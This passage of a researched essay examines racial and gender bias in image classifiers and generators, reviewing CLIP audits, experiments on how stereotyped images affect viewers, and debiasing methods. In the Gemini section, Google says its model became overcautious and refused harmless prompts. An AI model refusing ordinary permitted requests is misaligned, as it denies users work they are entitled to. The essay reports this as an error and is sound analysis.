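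The block remained in place after the scandal. In a 2018 WIRED article copied in the AI Incident Database, a Google spokesperson confirmed that "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" were blocked too. *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) reports on searches of a collection of 44 pictures. Google's app found the cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app had the same gap. Both apps could recognise lemurs, which look much less like people.

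Google told the newspaper that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, agreed with removing the label, at least for a while, because people rarely need to label a gorilla. The block prevents the insult, but it also prevents anyone outside Google from checking whether the underlying classifier has improved.

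Other products have made similar errors. A person familiar with Google's Nest security camera told The New York Times that the camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and that Google fixed this before release. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Facebook had asked people who watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates".

None of these reports states how often the errors happened. Mitchell points out that with billions of users, even a mistake that affects one person in a billion will be noticed. A single case can do harm, but it doesn't show whether one company's software is worse than another's.

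### Unequal accuracy and stereotyping

Two former Google employees blamed the "gorillas" label on a shortage of Black people in the training pictures. If they are right, the app had unequal accuracy, meaning it worked less well for one group than for others. The best-known measurement of unequal accuracy is "Gender Shades", Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 test of commercial gender classifiers. The programs often misclassified darker-skinned women but were wrong about under 1% of lighter-skinned men.

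Those programs gave wrong answers to a question that had a right one. When CLIP labels a portrait "criminal", the label reflects an association between a kind of face and a word. No feature of the face could make the label right, so it isn't inaccurate in the same sense.

The two problems can need different remedies. More photographs of darker-skinned women will probably help a program that classifies their gender badly, but more data of the same kind doesn't weaken a stereotype. The "gorillas" label involved both problems. The error may have come from too few pictures, and it was so hurtful because it repeated a stereotype.

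### OpenAI's tests of CLIP

OpenAI looked for both problems in CLIP. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) gave the model 10,000 faces from FairFace and a list of 21 labels. Fourteen labels named a race and a gender. The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often CLIP chose one of those seven.

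| Perceived group | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Black people received the non-human labels almost twice as often as the next group. White and Indian people received the crime labels most often, which seems to contradict the later tests by Birhane and colleagues, where Black and Latino men nearly always had the worst results.

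The results may differ because the tests used different labels. Birhane and colleagues included only one neutral label, "human being". OpenAI's test also included labels that named a race, and Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP assigns such labels readily to Black faces but much less readily to white ones. CLIP could therefore be more likely to label a white face "criminal" when none of the racial labels match it well. OpenAI didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, neither set of percentages is a general measure of whom CLIP associates with crime.

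CLIP gave a crime-related or non-human label to 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19 when "child" was not among the available labels. When Agarwal and colleagues added it, the rate fell to 14.7%, while the rate for people in their thirties barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%. A user who leaves out an obvious label may never notice how this affects teenagers.

The results also depend on which insult is tested. In *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (2025), CLIP's scores across seven groups of FairFace pictures ranged from 2 to 29 for "criminal" and from 35 to 83 for "fraudster". The two groups with the highest scores for "criminal" also had the highest scores for "citizen" and "person", so a high score for a crime word can partly reflect a tendency to match those faces with any of the words.

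Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI also tested the model on photographs of members of the United States Congress, this time accepting every label above a minimum probability. With the minimum at 4%, the most probable labels for both women and men included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered it to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The model had the same associations at both settings, so whether users saw them depended on the minimum the developer chose.

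### A robot that sorts faces

Robots can act on wrong labels that people could ignore on a screen. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested a robot that used CLIP to match spoken-style commands, such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box", to blocks with people's faces on them. According to ZME Science's *Are we breeding a generation of racist AI*, the robot was more likely to pick Black men as criminals, women as homemakers and Latino men as janitors.

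Hundt points out in a poster that no block in the scene showed a criminal, so the right response was to pack nothing. The researchers also scored a robot with its emergency stop pressed, and it did better than the working robot on key tasks because it never acted on a stereotype.

Hundt and colleagues conclude that developers should pause, rework or even wind down robot learning methods that act out stereotypes until they can show the results to be safe and just. This is a strong recommendation, given that hardly anyone would give a real robot the commands they tested. But the underlying failure is more general, because the robot could not recognise that a request had no valid answer. A more ordinary command, such as to hand a folder to the doctor in a room of several people, could set off the same association.

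OpenAI's tests and the robot experiment show how a stereotype could lead to allocative harm, but they don't measure how often it does. Neither studied decisions about real people, such as whether to hire or arrest someone.

### Pictures and text in Google searches

More people see pictures made by a model than are classified by one, and researchers have run controlled experiments on how seeing pictures affects people. The largest project, *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), studied ordinary web pictures, the kind that models learn from. The researchers took 3,495 social categories from WordNet, the dictionary that supplied ImageNet's labels, and in August 2020 downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each. Three crowd workers judged the gender of every face, and each category got a score from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men).

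For comparison, the researchers measured how closely each category's name was associated with words such as "she" and "he" in a model trained on Google News. The average score was 0.14 for the pictures, which means that about 57% of the faces were men, and 0.03 for the text. Scores for individual categories were also further from zero in pictures than in text.

The two scores are hard to compare because one is based on counts of faces and the other on distances between words. In the raw text scores, even "guy" reached only 0.33, so the researchers stretched the text scale so that its ends matched those of the picture scale. They report that other ways of adjusting it gave the same result.

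Across 685 occupations, the average was 0.08 in American labour statistics (about 54% men), 0.15 in the pictures (about 57.5% men) and 0 in the text. The pictures therefore exaggerated men's share by a few points, while the text made the jobs look balanced when they were not. The pictures were also closer than the text to what 2,500 people said they expected.

Pictures can distort age too. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* describes an analysis of 1.4 million online images, which suggests that they show women as younger than men across occupations.

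### What people believed after searching

In March 2022, Guilbeault and colleagues tested the effect on 423 people from a nationally representative American sample. One group searched Google Images for 22 occupations, such as "geneticist" and "dressmaker", and uploaded a picture of each. Another uploaded written descriptions from Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, everyone rated the gender they most associated with an occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

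The researchers then measured the strength of the associations on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring the sign. Associations were 0.06 stronger on average among people who had searched for pictures than in either of the other groups, which hardly differed from each other. That average difference is small, but the difference was much larger for some jobs. "Model" averaged −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after picture searches.

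People rated each occupation right after uploading a picture of it, so someone who had just chosen a photograph of a female model may have been thinking of that photograph rather than of models in general. The ratings therefore show that pictures affect a judgment made moments later, but not whether anyone held a different belief the next day.

For a longer-lasting effect, the researchers used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. In one round, a person presses one key for words about men or science and another for words about women or the liberal arts. In another round, the pairs are swapped. The score is

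D = (average time with the stereotype reversed − average time with the stereotype) / standard deviation of the times

If someone takes 850 milliseconds with the pairs reversed and 780 with the stereotyped pairs, and the standard deviation is 350, then D = 70/350 = 0.2. A positive score means the person finds the stereotyped pairs easier.

Immediately after the task, the picture group scored 0.11 higher than the control group. It scored only 0.05 higher than the text group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Three days later, only the picture group still scored significantly higher than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive because psychologists dispute the test's reliability and because its scores varied more across the team's own studies than people's stated ratings did.

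### Generated pictures of financial managers

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold 44.3% of these jobs.

The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 rounds, they saw portraits of six people, a man and a woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and clicked on the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. A control group saw abstract patterns called fractals instead.

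| Share of choices that were white men | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saw Stable Diffusion's managers | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Saw fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% |

Random clicking would give 16.7%, so participants already favoured white men. The share rose by 5.8 percentage points after participants saw the generated pictures and fell by 1.1 points in the control group. The difference was significant, with a Cohen's d of 0.46, or nearly half a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 points, so the true effect could be tiny or quite large. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same pattern.

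The comparison with people who saw fractals rules out a drift towards white men caused only by repeating the task. But a comparison with people who saw a balanced set of managers would have been a better test of the stereotype itself. Participants also knew that the pictures showed financial managers, and some may have treated them as a hint about the answer. Glickman and Sharot accept that learning from the pictures could be rational for someone who thinks AI is well informed. They tested people only immediately after they saw the pictures, so the study doesn't show how long the shift lasts.

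Another of their experiments suggests that people trust an answer more when they think it came from an AI. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw someone else's answer. They switched to a differing answer 11% of the time when it came from another person, and 32% of the time when the researchers presented another person's answer as an AI's. The task did not involve race or gender, so the experiment supports the idea that people trust AI more but doesn't measure how much this affects the spread of stereotypes.

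### When stereotyped pictures had no effect

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, ran a larger test with 1,881 Americans in three studies. They presented real pictures from SDXL as the output of a new generator and controlled how many women and men appeared. Participants saw four pictures for each of 12 jobs, half of them stereotypically male, such as physicist, and half stereotypically female, such as nurse. A comparison group saw only things such as books, phones and a bird. Everyone then took an implicit association test that paired men and women with brilliance and friendliness. These are the average D scores:

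| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only neutral things | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures at all | | 0.18 | |
| All four people fit the stereotype | 0.18 | | |
| Three of four fit the stereotype | 0.15 | | |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| All four contradict the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not raise the scores. For the most stereotyped set, the upper limit of the confidence interval was an increase of 0.16 standard deviations over the neutral group. Sim and colleagues suggest that participants already linked men with brilliance, and that 48 more stereotyped pictures were too few to strengthen the link.

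The claim in the paper's title depends on the results for pictures that contradict the stereotype. In Study 1 these pictures lowered the score by 0.10, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. In Study 2 the score was 0.11 with these pictures and 0.15 with neutral ones. That difference was not significant, although the abstract reports that it was. The reduction was significant only in comparison with people who had seen no pictures. In Study 3 the score was slightly higher than in the neutral group. A simple average of the three comparisons with neutral pictures gives a reduction of about 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so it could be due to chance.

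The pictures also had no significant effect on what people openly said about gender and brilliance. The researchers retested some Study 1 participants about ten weeks later, but they report this only as a supplementary study and don't claim a lasting effect in their main findings.

These results don't directly contradict the other two experiments. Guilbeault's and Glickman's participants judged the same jobs they had just seen in pictures, while Sim's participants had to generalize from physicists and nurses to brilliance. There is therefore good evidence that pictures shift people's judgments about a specific job over the next few minutes, but only weak evidence that they shift broader beliefs about men and women.

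### Small effects and many viewers

A shift of 0.06 on a rating scale, or a few extra clicks on white men, may be too small and brief to matter. Glickman and Sharot argue that even temporary effects could have large consequences, because so many people see generated pictures so often, but they infer this from the scale of exposure and haven't measured it. Small effects would have large consequences only if they lasted until the next exposure, or if people made important decisions before the effects faded.

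Sim and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio in which people who had seen more stereotyped search results for a job favoured men more in hiring decisions. These decisions were also made in an experiment, but they are closer to denying someone a real job than a word-sorting test is.

Stereotypes can also spread without changing anyone's mind. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* describes five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults, who made fewer biased choices when fewer of the AI-generated options were stereotyped. Making people aware of the problem did not stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless. Someone designing a leaflet may have no fixed idea of what an engineer looks like and still pick a man because the generator offered four images, all of men, and the leaflet stays in circulation after any effect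 on the designer has worn off.

There is little direct evidence of lasting harm to viewers. The longest-lasting effect found in these experiments is the three-day result from Guilbeault and colleagues, and it comes from the measure they trust less. Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often scored higher on hostile sexism, with a correlation of 0.21 in Study 2. But sexist attitudes may come first. The correlation could also arise if men use generators more, since men scored higher on hostile sexism than women. To find out whether generators increase sexism, researchers would need to follow the same users for months and compare them with people who saw more balanced pictures.

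### The people in the photographs

Some of the harm to people whose photographs are in the data comes before any model produces a picture. A woman in one of ImageNet's voyeuristic photographs, or in one of LAION-400M's pictures of rape, loses control over the picture as soon as someone copies it, whether or not a model learns a stereotype from it. This harm can last much longer than the effects in the viewing experiments, because copies remain after the dataset is gone.

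Training can further reduce privacy by linking faces to names. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether CLIP could match about 8,000 photographs of celebrities to the right names from a list of 100. It was right 59.2% of the time, and 43.3% of the time with a list of 1,000, where guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. CLIP had learned the names from the text beside the celebrities' pictures, without being trained specifically to recognise people.

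Celebrities appear in far more photographs than most people do, so these figures are weak evidence of the risk to a private person. Agarwal and colleagues expect that more powerful models will need fewer pictures to learn a name. A teacher whose name and portrait appear on a school website might then become recognisable too, but the researchers didn't test anyone like that.

Little is documented about what later happens to people whose photos are in these datasets. Prabhu and Birhane's reverse image searches showed that a blackmailer could identify women in ImageNet, but not that anyone had done so. Using people's images without their consent is a harm in itself, and it can affect the people a company is trying to serve better. In 2019 Google wanted more scans of faces with dark skin to improve face recognition on Android phones. The New York Times reported that the contractors Google hired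 to collect them had targeted homeless people and students. Google executives called the incident "very disturbing".

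## Attempts to repair the data, the model and the prompt

Google's contractors were collecting new photographs to fill a gap in the data, but most attempts to reduce stereotypes start from the pictures or the model a developer already has. The developer can rebalance the training data, change the model or the way it produces pictures, or rewrite the user's prompt. Rebalancing is usually the most expensive, because the developer has to train the model on the rebalanced data, and rewriting prompts is the cheapest.

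### Balancing headcounts and breaking associations

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models at Google DeepMind to test whether balancing the data makes CLIP less biased. They separate the goal of bringing each group's share of the pictures to a target, such as 50% women, from the goal of making a job equally common among the women and the men in the data.

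In the invented chef dataset, deleting men at random can equalize the headcounts without breaking the association between gender and occupation. The dataset has 400 women, 30 of them chefs, and 600 men, 70 of them chefs. If a developer deletes 200 men at random, about 47 male chefs remain among 400 men, so 7.5% of the women and 11.7% of the men are chefs, as before. To break the association as well, the developer has to delete 40 male chefs and 160 other men, which leaves 30 chefs among the 400 women and 30 among the 400 men.

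Nobody can make such choices by hand for many jobs and a billion pairs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wrote a program that gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, its chance of staying in the dataset. The program searches for weights that meet both goals for every job while staying as close as possible to a uniform rate. In their data, it could keep about 90% of the pairs.

Even then, a stereotype can return through a proxy, which is something else in the pictures that is associated with both the job and the gender. Suppose the balanced data has equal numbers of female and male pilots, but other pictures in the dataset show machines mostly with men. Pilots sit in cockpits, which look like machines, so CLIP may still place "pilot" closer to men. In some runs, the researchers also balanced likely proxies suggested by a language model, such as "computer" and "briefcase", but this helps only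 with the proxies that have been identified.

To test for a general preference, they had the models choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 ImageNet pictures. Few of the pictures show people, so a fair model should favour neither word. Balancing reduced the preference, and adding the proxies often reduced it further. Balancing also weakened the link between gender and jobs, but adding the proxies gave a worse result than balancing alone, so the pilot problem remains unsolved. The researchers think the program could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

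The two kinds of bias also responded differently to late repairs. Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training substantially changed the general preference but had little effect on the links with jobs, which changed gradually as more of the training used balanced data.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on 10 billion examples. They showed it pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, and asked which person had a given job. The gap for the most skewed job narrowed modestly. On FairFace portraits, it fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points, which means the model picked the favoured gender in about 65% of pairs, down from 69%. On MIAP, which shows people in everyday scenes, the gap fell from 28.4 to 20.5 points.

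The main drawback was that balancing removed pictures of people. The CLIP models became better at classifying objects but worse at matching captions to pictures in COCO, where more than 40% of the pictures include people. SigLIP improved at both tasks, and its score on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. But the researchers had first discarded pairs whose words and pictures matched poorly, and in Hong and colleagues' test a filter of that kind removed more pictures of women than of men. Balancing for gender afterwards would not restore any other group that the filter had reduced.

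The study covers only perceived gender and doesn't include image generators. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI reweighted its data only to undo the effect of its own filters, so there is little direct evidence on how much balancing would help a generator. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing alone is not enough even for CLIP.

### Steering a finished model

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, leave the trained model as it is and change the guidance. Their software checks whether the prompt contains a concept from a table of known biases, such as "firefighter". If it does, the software picks a gender at random, with whatever odds the user has set. It then pushes the picture towards that gender at each denoising step. If it picks a woman, the calculation is roughly

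new estimate = guided estimate + s × (estimate for "female person" − estimate for "male person")

where s sets the strength of the push. For a man, the last two estimates change places. Because the starting noise stays the same, the new picture usually keeps its composition, with a different person in it.

The researchers tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 jobs and even odds. They divided the jobs into those that leaned towards women and those that leaned towards men. After the intervention, the median job in each group was within 4 points of an even split, according to an automatic classifier, though some jobs were further off. The prompt for the face of a dishwasher was hard to correct because the word also means a machine, and most of the images for it in LAION-5B show machines.

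Fair Diffusion has no effect on a concept missing from the table. Instructions to depict non-binary people gave unreliable results. A user can also set the odds to make the pictures more stereotyped, as Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge.

### Training towards a target

Extra training can build the new proportions into the model, so that it needs no table. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) have the model produce a batch of pictures for a prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender or race of each face. The program then works out the smallest change that would bring the batch to the target. If a batch shows eight men and two women and the target is an even split, the program would typically choose the three men whose faces the classifier rates as least clearly male. Training penalises the model until those pictures show women. A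 second penalty keeps every picture similar to the one the original model would have made.

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 jobs and tested it on 50 others. The table gives the average difference between groups' shares of the pictures, in percentage points. A gender gap of 67 could mean 83.5% men and 16.5% women.

| Trained to balance | Gender gap | Race gap | Gap between combinations of gender and race | People aged about 40 or over |
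|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 67 | 42 | 21 | 20.2% |
| Gender | 23 | 44 | 20 | |
| Race | 74 | 12 | 14 | |
| Gender and race | 16 | 9 | 6 | 14.7% |
| Gender and race, with 25% older people | 15 | 9 | 6 | 24.8% |

The method came close to its targets, but it could worsen imbalances in characteristics it didn't target. Balancing race alone slightly widened the gender gap, and balancing gender and race together made older people appear less often. When Shen and colleagues added a target for age, they applied it within each combination of gender and race. Otherwise the model could have met the overall targets by showing young white women and old Black men.

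The race figures are less impressive than they look, because a model could meet the target without showing any Middle Eastern people. Classifiers had trouble telling white, Middle Eastern and Latino people apart, so the researchers merged them into one group.

When the researchers retrained the denoising network, it also sometimes exploited the classifier's errors by making faces that the classifier labelled as one gender but people would see as the other. Skin texture sometimes got worse as well, and the researchers recommend retraining the text encoder instead, which reduced the gender gap almost as much. The improvement was smaller for prompts unlike those used in training. For 40 more varied prompts, such as one for an oil painting of a philosopher reading, the race gap fell only from 39 to 30 points.

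Shen and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, debiasVL, which removes biased directions from the encoding of the prompt. When they applied debiasVL to gender, the gender gap rose from 67 to 98 points. The image network can still generate people of the same gender nearly every time after information about gender is removed from the text.

### How a group can vanish from balanced totals

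Suppose a model makes 100 pictures of doctors, and the target is equal numbers of women and men and equal numbers from four racial groups.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Black | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Asian | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Indian | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The totals for gender and for race are perfect, yet there are no Black women. An audit that checks gender and race separately would find no gap. Even an audit of all eight combinations can understate the problem if it reports an average. By Shen and colleagues' measure, the average difference between pairs of combinations here is under 10 points, less than half of what they found for the original Stable Diffusion.

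Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, report the largest gap instead of the average:

score = largest value of |share in the generated pictures − share in the reference pictures|

In this simplified form, the score for the doctors is 12.5 points, since each combination should have 12.5 of the 100 pictures and Black women have none. The full version can use more complicated groupings than single combinations.

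Jung and colleagues also used the score to retrain a model. At each step, the program finds the grouping with the largest gap and trains the model to shrink it. Correcting only the current largest gap can undo earlier progress. For example, the model may balance gender and then lose that balance while it corrects race. The program therefore keeps recent pictures and gaps in memory and works on them together.

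The researchers compared the result with Fair Diffusion and ITI-GEN, an earlier method that they set up to cover gender, age and race. The average scores for jobs such as chef, nurse and taxi driver use the full version of the measure, so they are not percentages. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Gender only | Gender, age and race |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1.18 | 1.89 |
| Fair Diffusion, set to balance gender | 0.27 | 1.32 |
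| ITI-GEN | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Jung and colleagues' method | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Fair Diffusion cut the gender score by 77% but the combined score by only 30%. Jung and colleagues' method cut the combined score by 87%, and its pictures still matched their prompts about as well as the original model's. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they trained their model to lower the same score they tested it on. Classifiers based on CLIP supplied the labels for gender, age and race.

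Somebody still has to decide which groups matter, because no method can check every possible group. Jung and colleagues note that 27 characteristics can define more than 7 billion combinations, so an audit of them all would need about as many pictures as there are people in the world.

### Rewriting the prompt

A company can also change the user's prompt instead of the model. If a user types "a photo of a firefighter", the software could add "a South Asian woman" without showing the change. This works because models usually follow explicit words about gender. A general appeal to fairness works less well. Shen and colleagues tested a method that adds a statement that anyone can do the job, regardless of gender, and the gender gap fell only from 67 to 56 points.

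OpenAI introduced a change of this general kind for DALL·E 2 in July 2022. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, it applied when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, and was meant to reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI called it a technique "applied at the system level" and did not say whether it added words to the prompt. After the change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but OpenAI gave no starting rate, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

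OpenAI was more open about DALL·E 3 in 2023. In early trials, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to add more varied descriptions of people when it rewrote a prompt. It scored several versions of the system by how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines. The instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and having GPT-4 rewrite the prompt a second time raised it to 75.3. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0 because a second rewrite made the system slower and more complex.

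Rewriting a prompt can distort the user's request. OpenAI found that early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to nonhuman things. A word meant for one person can also affect another. In a test prompt about a concert, describing the guitarist as Asian also made the violinist, whose race was not specified, look Asian. Naming a group can also bring in stereotypes about it, such as the run-down houses in Bianchi and colleagues' pictures of African men.

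### Gemini's historical pictures

Google added a feature to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024 that generated pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to show white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google paused the feature on Thursday, 22 February, and published an explanation the next day.

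In response, Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", and an Indian minister suggested that Gemini might have broken Indian law, as Eastern Mirror (2024) reported. The argument later continued in government orders on AI neutrality.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because Gemini's users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want people of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". According to Raghavan, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

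The first fault explains the Vikings, and the second could explain refusals to show white people. Raghavan said that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group, and that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce that image.

Raghavan did not say whether the "tuning" rewrote prompts, changed the model or did both. A simple rule that adds variety whenever a prompt names no race would produce the same error. It would add variety to "a German soldier in 1943", even though the date and nationality limit who could plausibly appear. To avoid the error, the software has to infer such limits from the prompt even when it doesn't mention race.

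OpenAI later published a test for this. It used prompts with a predictable answer, such as "The founding fathers", and counted how often the people in the images matched it. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o's image generator scored 97%. The company expects the model to comply when a user explicitly asks for a different race or gender, even if the result is historically wrong.

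### What developers document in late 2026

The same March 2025 document has detailed figures on who appears when a prompt doesn't specify gender or race. The test prompts for individuals included "a happy person" and "a doctor".

| Pictures of individuals | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |

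GPT-4o's pictures varied more by race, but more than half of the prompts still produced the same gender 20 times in a row. Its pictures of groups were closer to balanced, with 56% men. OpenAI planned to repair the model itself by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training.

OpenAI's later system cards, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), don't report any such figures. They describe how the company blocks sexual, violent or hateful pictures and limits biological risks. The September card's hate category tests whether the system stops users from making hateful pictures, not who appears when a user asks for a doctor. Neither card mentions adding variety to prompts. In the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, a reasoning model develops a basic prompt into a fuller plan, but OpenAI doesn't explain how the model chooses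 which people to show.

Google DeepMind writes on its page for Nano Banana 2 that it evaluates the model for "representation", but the page's safety section has no results.

Public documents don't show whether the leading products still diversify the people in their images in late 2026, or how. A system card that doesn't mention a method is weak evidence either way, since OpenAI could have kept an older one without describing it again. Balestri's audit is better evidence, at least for slightly older models, because its nearly all-white results are hard to reconcile with a strong rule that adds racial variety.

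### What proportions to aim for

Each of these repairs needs a target, and the people who build them often leave the choice to someone else. *FairGen* (2025), which presents another way to steer a diffusion model, leaves the definition of a fair distribution out of scope because what counts as fair may depend on the use.

For some prompts, an even split between men and women is inaccurate. Jung and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't lose points for showing only men when someone asks for a player at the 2022 FIFA World Cup. They also tried a prompt for a programmer of ENIAC, an early American computer whose six programmers were women. Stable Diffusion showed mostly men. Fair Diffusion came closer to an even split, reducing the gap from 0.40 to 0.03, but its pictures were still 0.32 away from the results on Google Images, which mostly showed women.

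The dispute is about prompts such as "a lawyer", which have no single right answer. Supporters of equal shares can point out that viewers would then see women and men in every job. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that this could encourage young people to follow their interests despite the stereotypes. They also see a case for temporarily giving an underrepresented group more than an equal share, for example in advertising. But equal shares depend on how someone divides people into groups. Shen and colleagues use four racial groups and count white, Middle Eastern and Latino people as one of them, so together these people get 25% of the pictures. If they counted as three groups out of seven, they would get 43%.

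Matching actual statistics avoids that problem and gives an accurate picture of who does a job, which a teacher preparing a lesson on inequality at work might want. But it preserves the stereotype, and small groups rarely appear. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, so someone who asks a model that matches this share for four pictures of a lawyer would see no Black lawyer 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

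Those are American figures, and they make little sense for a user in Nigeria or Japan. In 2022, OpenAI aimed to reflect the world's population. By 2025, its long-term aim was to tailor pictures to the user's location, and it admitted that its current choices might not match any particular culture or region. Local proportions would probably look most natural to the user, but minorities would rarely appear in pictures made for a country where most people look alike. The user's location is also a poor guide if the picture is meant for readers elsewhere.

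Many researchers would let the user decide the demographic mix of the pictures a model generates. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) aims to give a batch of pictures a chosen mix of gender, race or age without access to the model. It also describes DiffusionWorldViewer, a tool that shows users the mix a model produces and lets them adjust it to the perspective they want. This approach suits a publisher that needs 200 illustrations and has a policy on who should appear in them.

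It does less for someone who wants one picture and never opens the settings, because the company still has to choose a default. The default probably matters a lot, since the experiments on AI-generated options suggest that people's choices depend on what the generator offers.

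## What critics say developers neglected, and how developers answer

Critics argue that many of the developers who built the datasets and released the models described so far should have checked for harm first. The evidence for this criticism is stronger for some developers than for others.

### Collecting first and checking later

In their 2021 audit, Birhane and colleagues accused LAION-400M's makers of gathering pictures without properly examining them. They pointed out that LAION promised on its fundraising page to add at least a billion image-text pairs for every $5,000, while cleaning costs far more because it takes specialised software and people who can bear to look at the results. For Conceptual Captions, an earlier dataset from Google, image filters that included pornography detectors removed more than 65% of the candidates. LAION's makers discarded an even larger share, but they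 chose images that matched their text and only flagged the explicit ones.

LAION-400M's developers used CLIP to filter image-caption pairs, although OpenAI put any deployed use of CLIP out of scope in its documentation and warned against untested uses. Birhane and colleagues tried the filter on a portrait of Eileen Collins, an American astronaut. The caption "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, while one that called Collins a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. With LAION-400M's cut-off of 0.3, the filter would have discarded the first caption and kept the second. Birhane and colleagues wrote both captions themselves, so the example shows that CLIP can score a sexist caption higher than an accurate one, but not how often it did so in the real data.

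LAION's makers answer that the dataset was for research. In the paper on LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues advise against using it for finished industrial products. But LAION had released LAION-400M under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, trained on parts of LAION-5B, became a commercial product. Birhane and colleagues object that LAION left its users to deal with copyright and with requests to delete pictures. They suggest a licence restricted to non-commercial research. This would have matched LAION's stated purpose, but it would not have helped the people in the pictures, who had not been asked for permission.

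Another defence, that errors average out in a large enough dataset, fails for stereotypes because they all skew the data in the same direction.

### Whether the models reflect the world

When Bloomberg asked about its results in 2023, Stability AI replied that all AI models have biases that reflect the datasets they are trained on. A year earlier, OpenAI had also attributed most of the skew toward men in its results for the prompt "a ceo" to its training data.

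The training data explains much of the bias, but this defence is weaker when people shorten it to "the model reflects the world", because the web doesn't represent the world accurately. Women are far more common among American judges than in Bloomberg's pictures of them. Real-world conditions also don't explain why a request for an African man's mansion produced a hut. And developers who blame the data have usually chosen and filtered it themselves, then decided how to tune the model. OpenAI's own test found that filtering the data increased the share of men in its model's pictures of chief executives.

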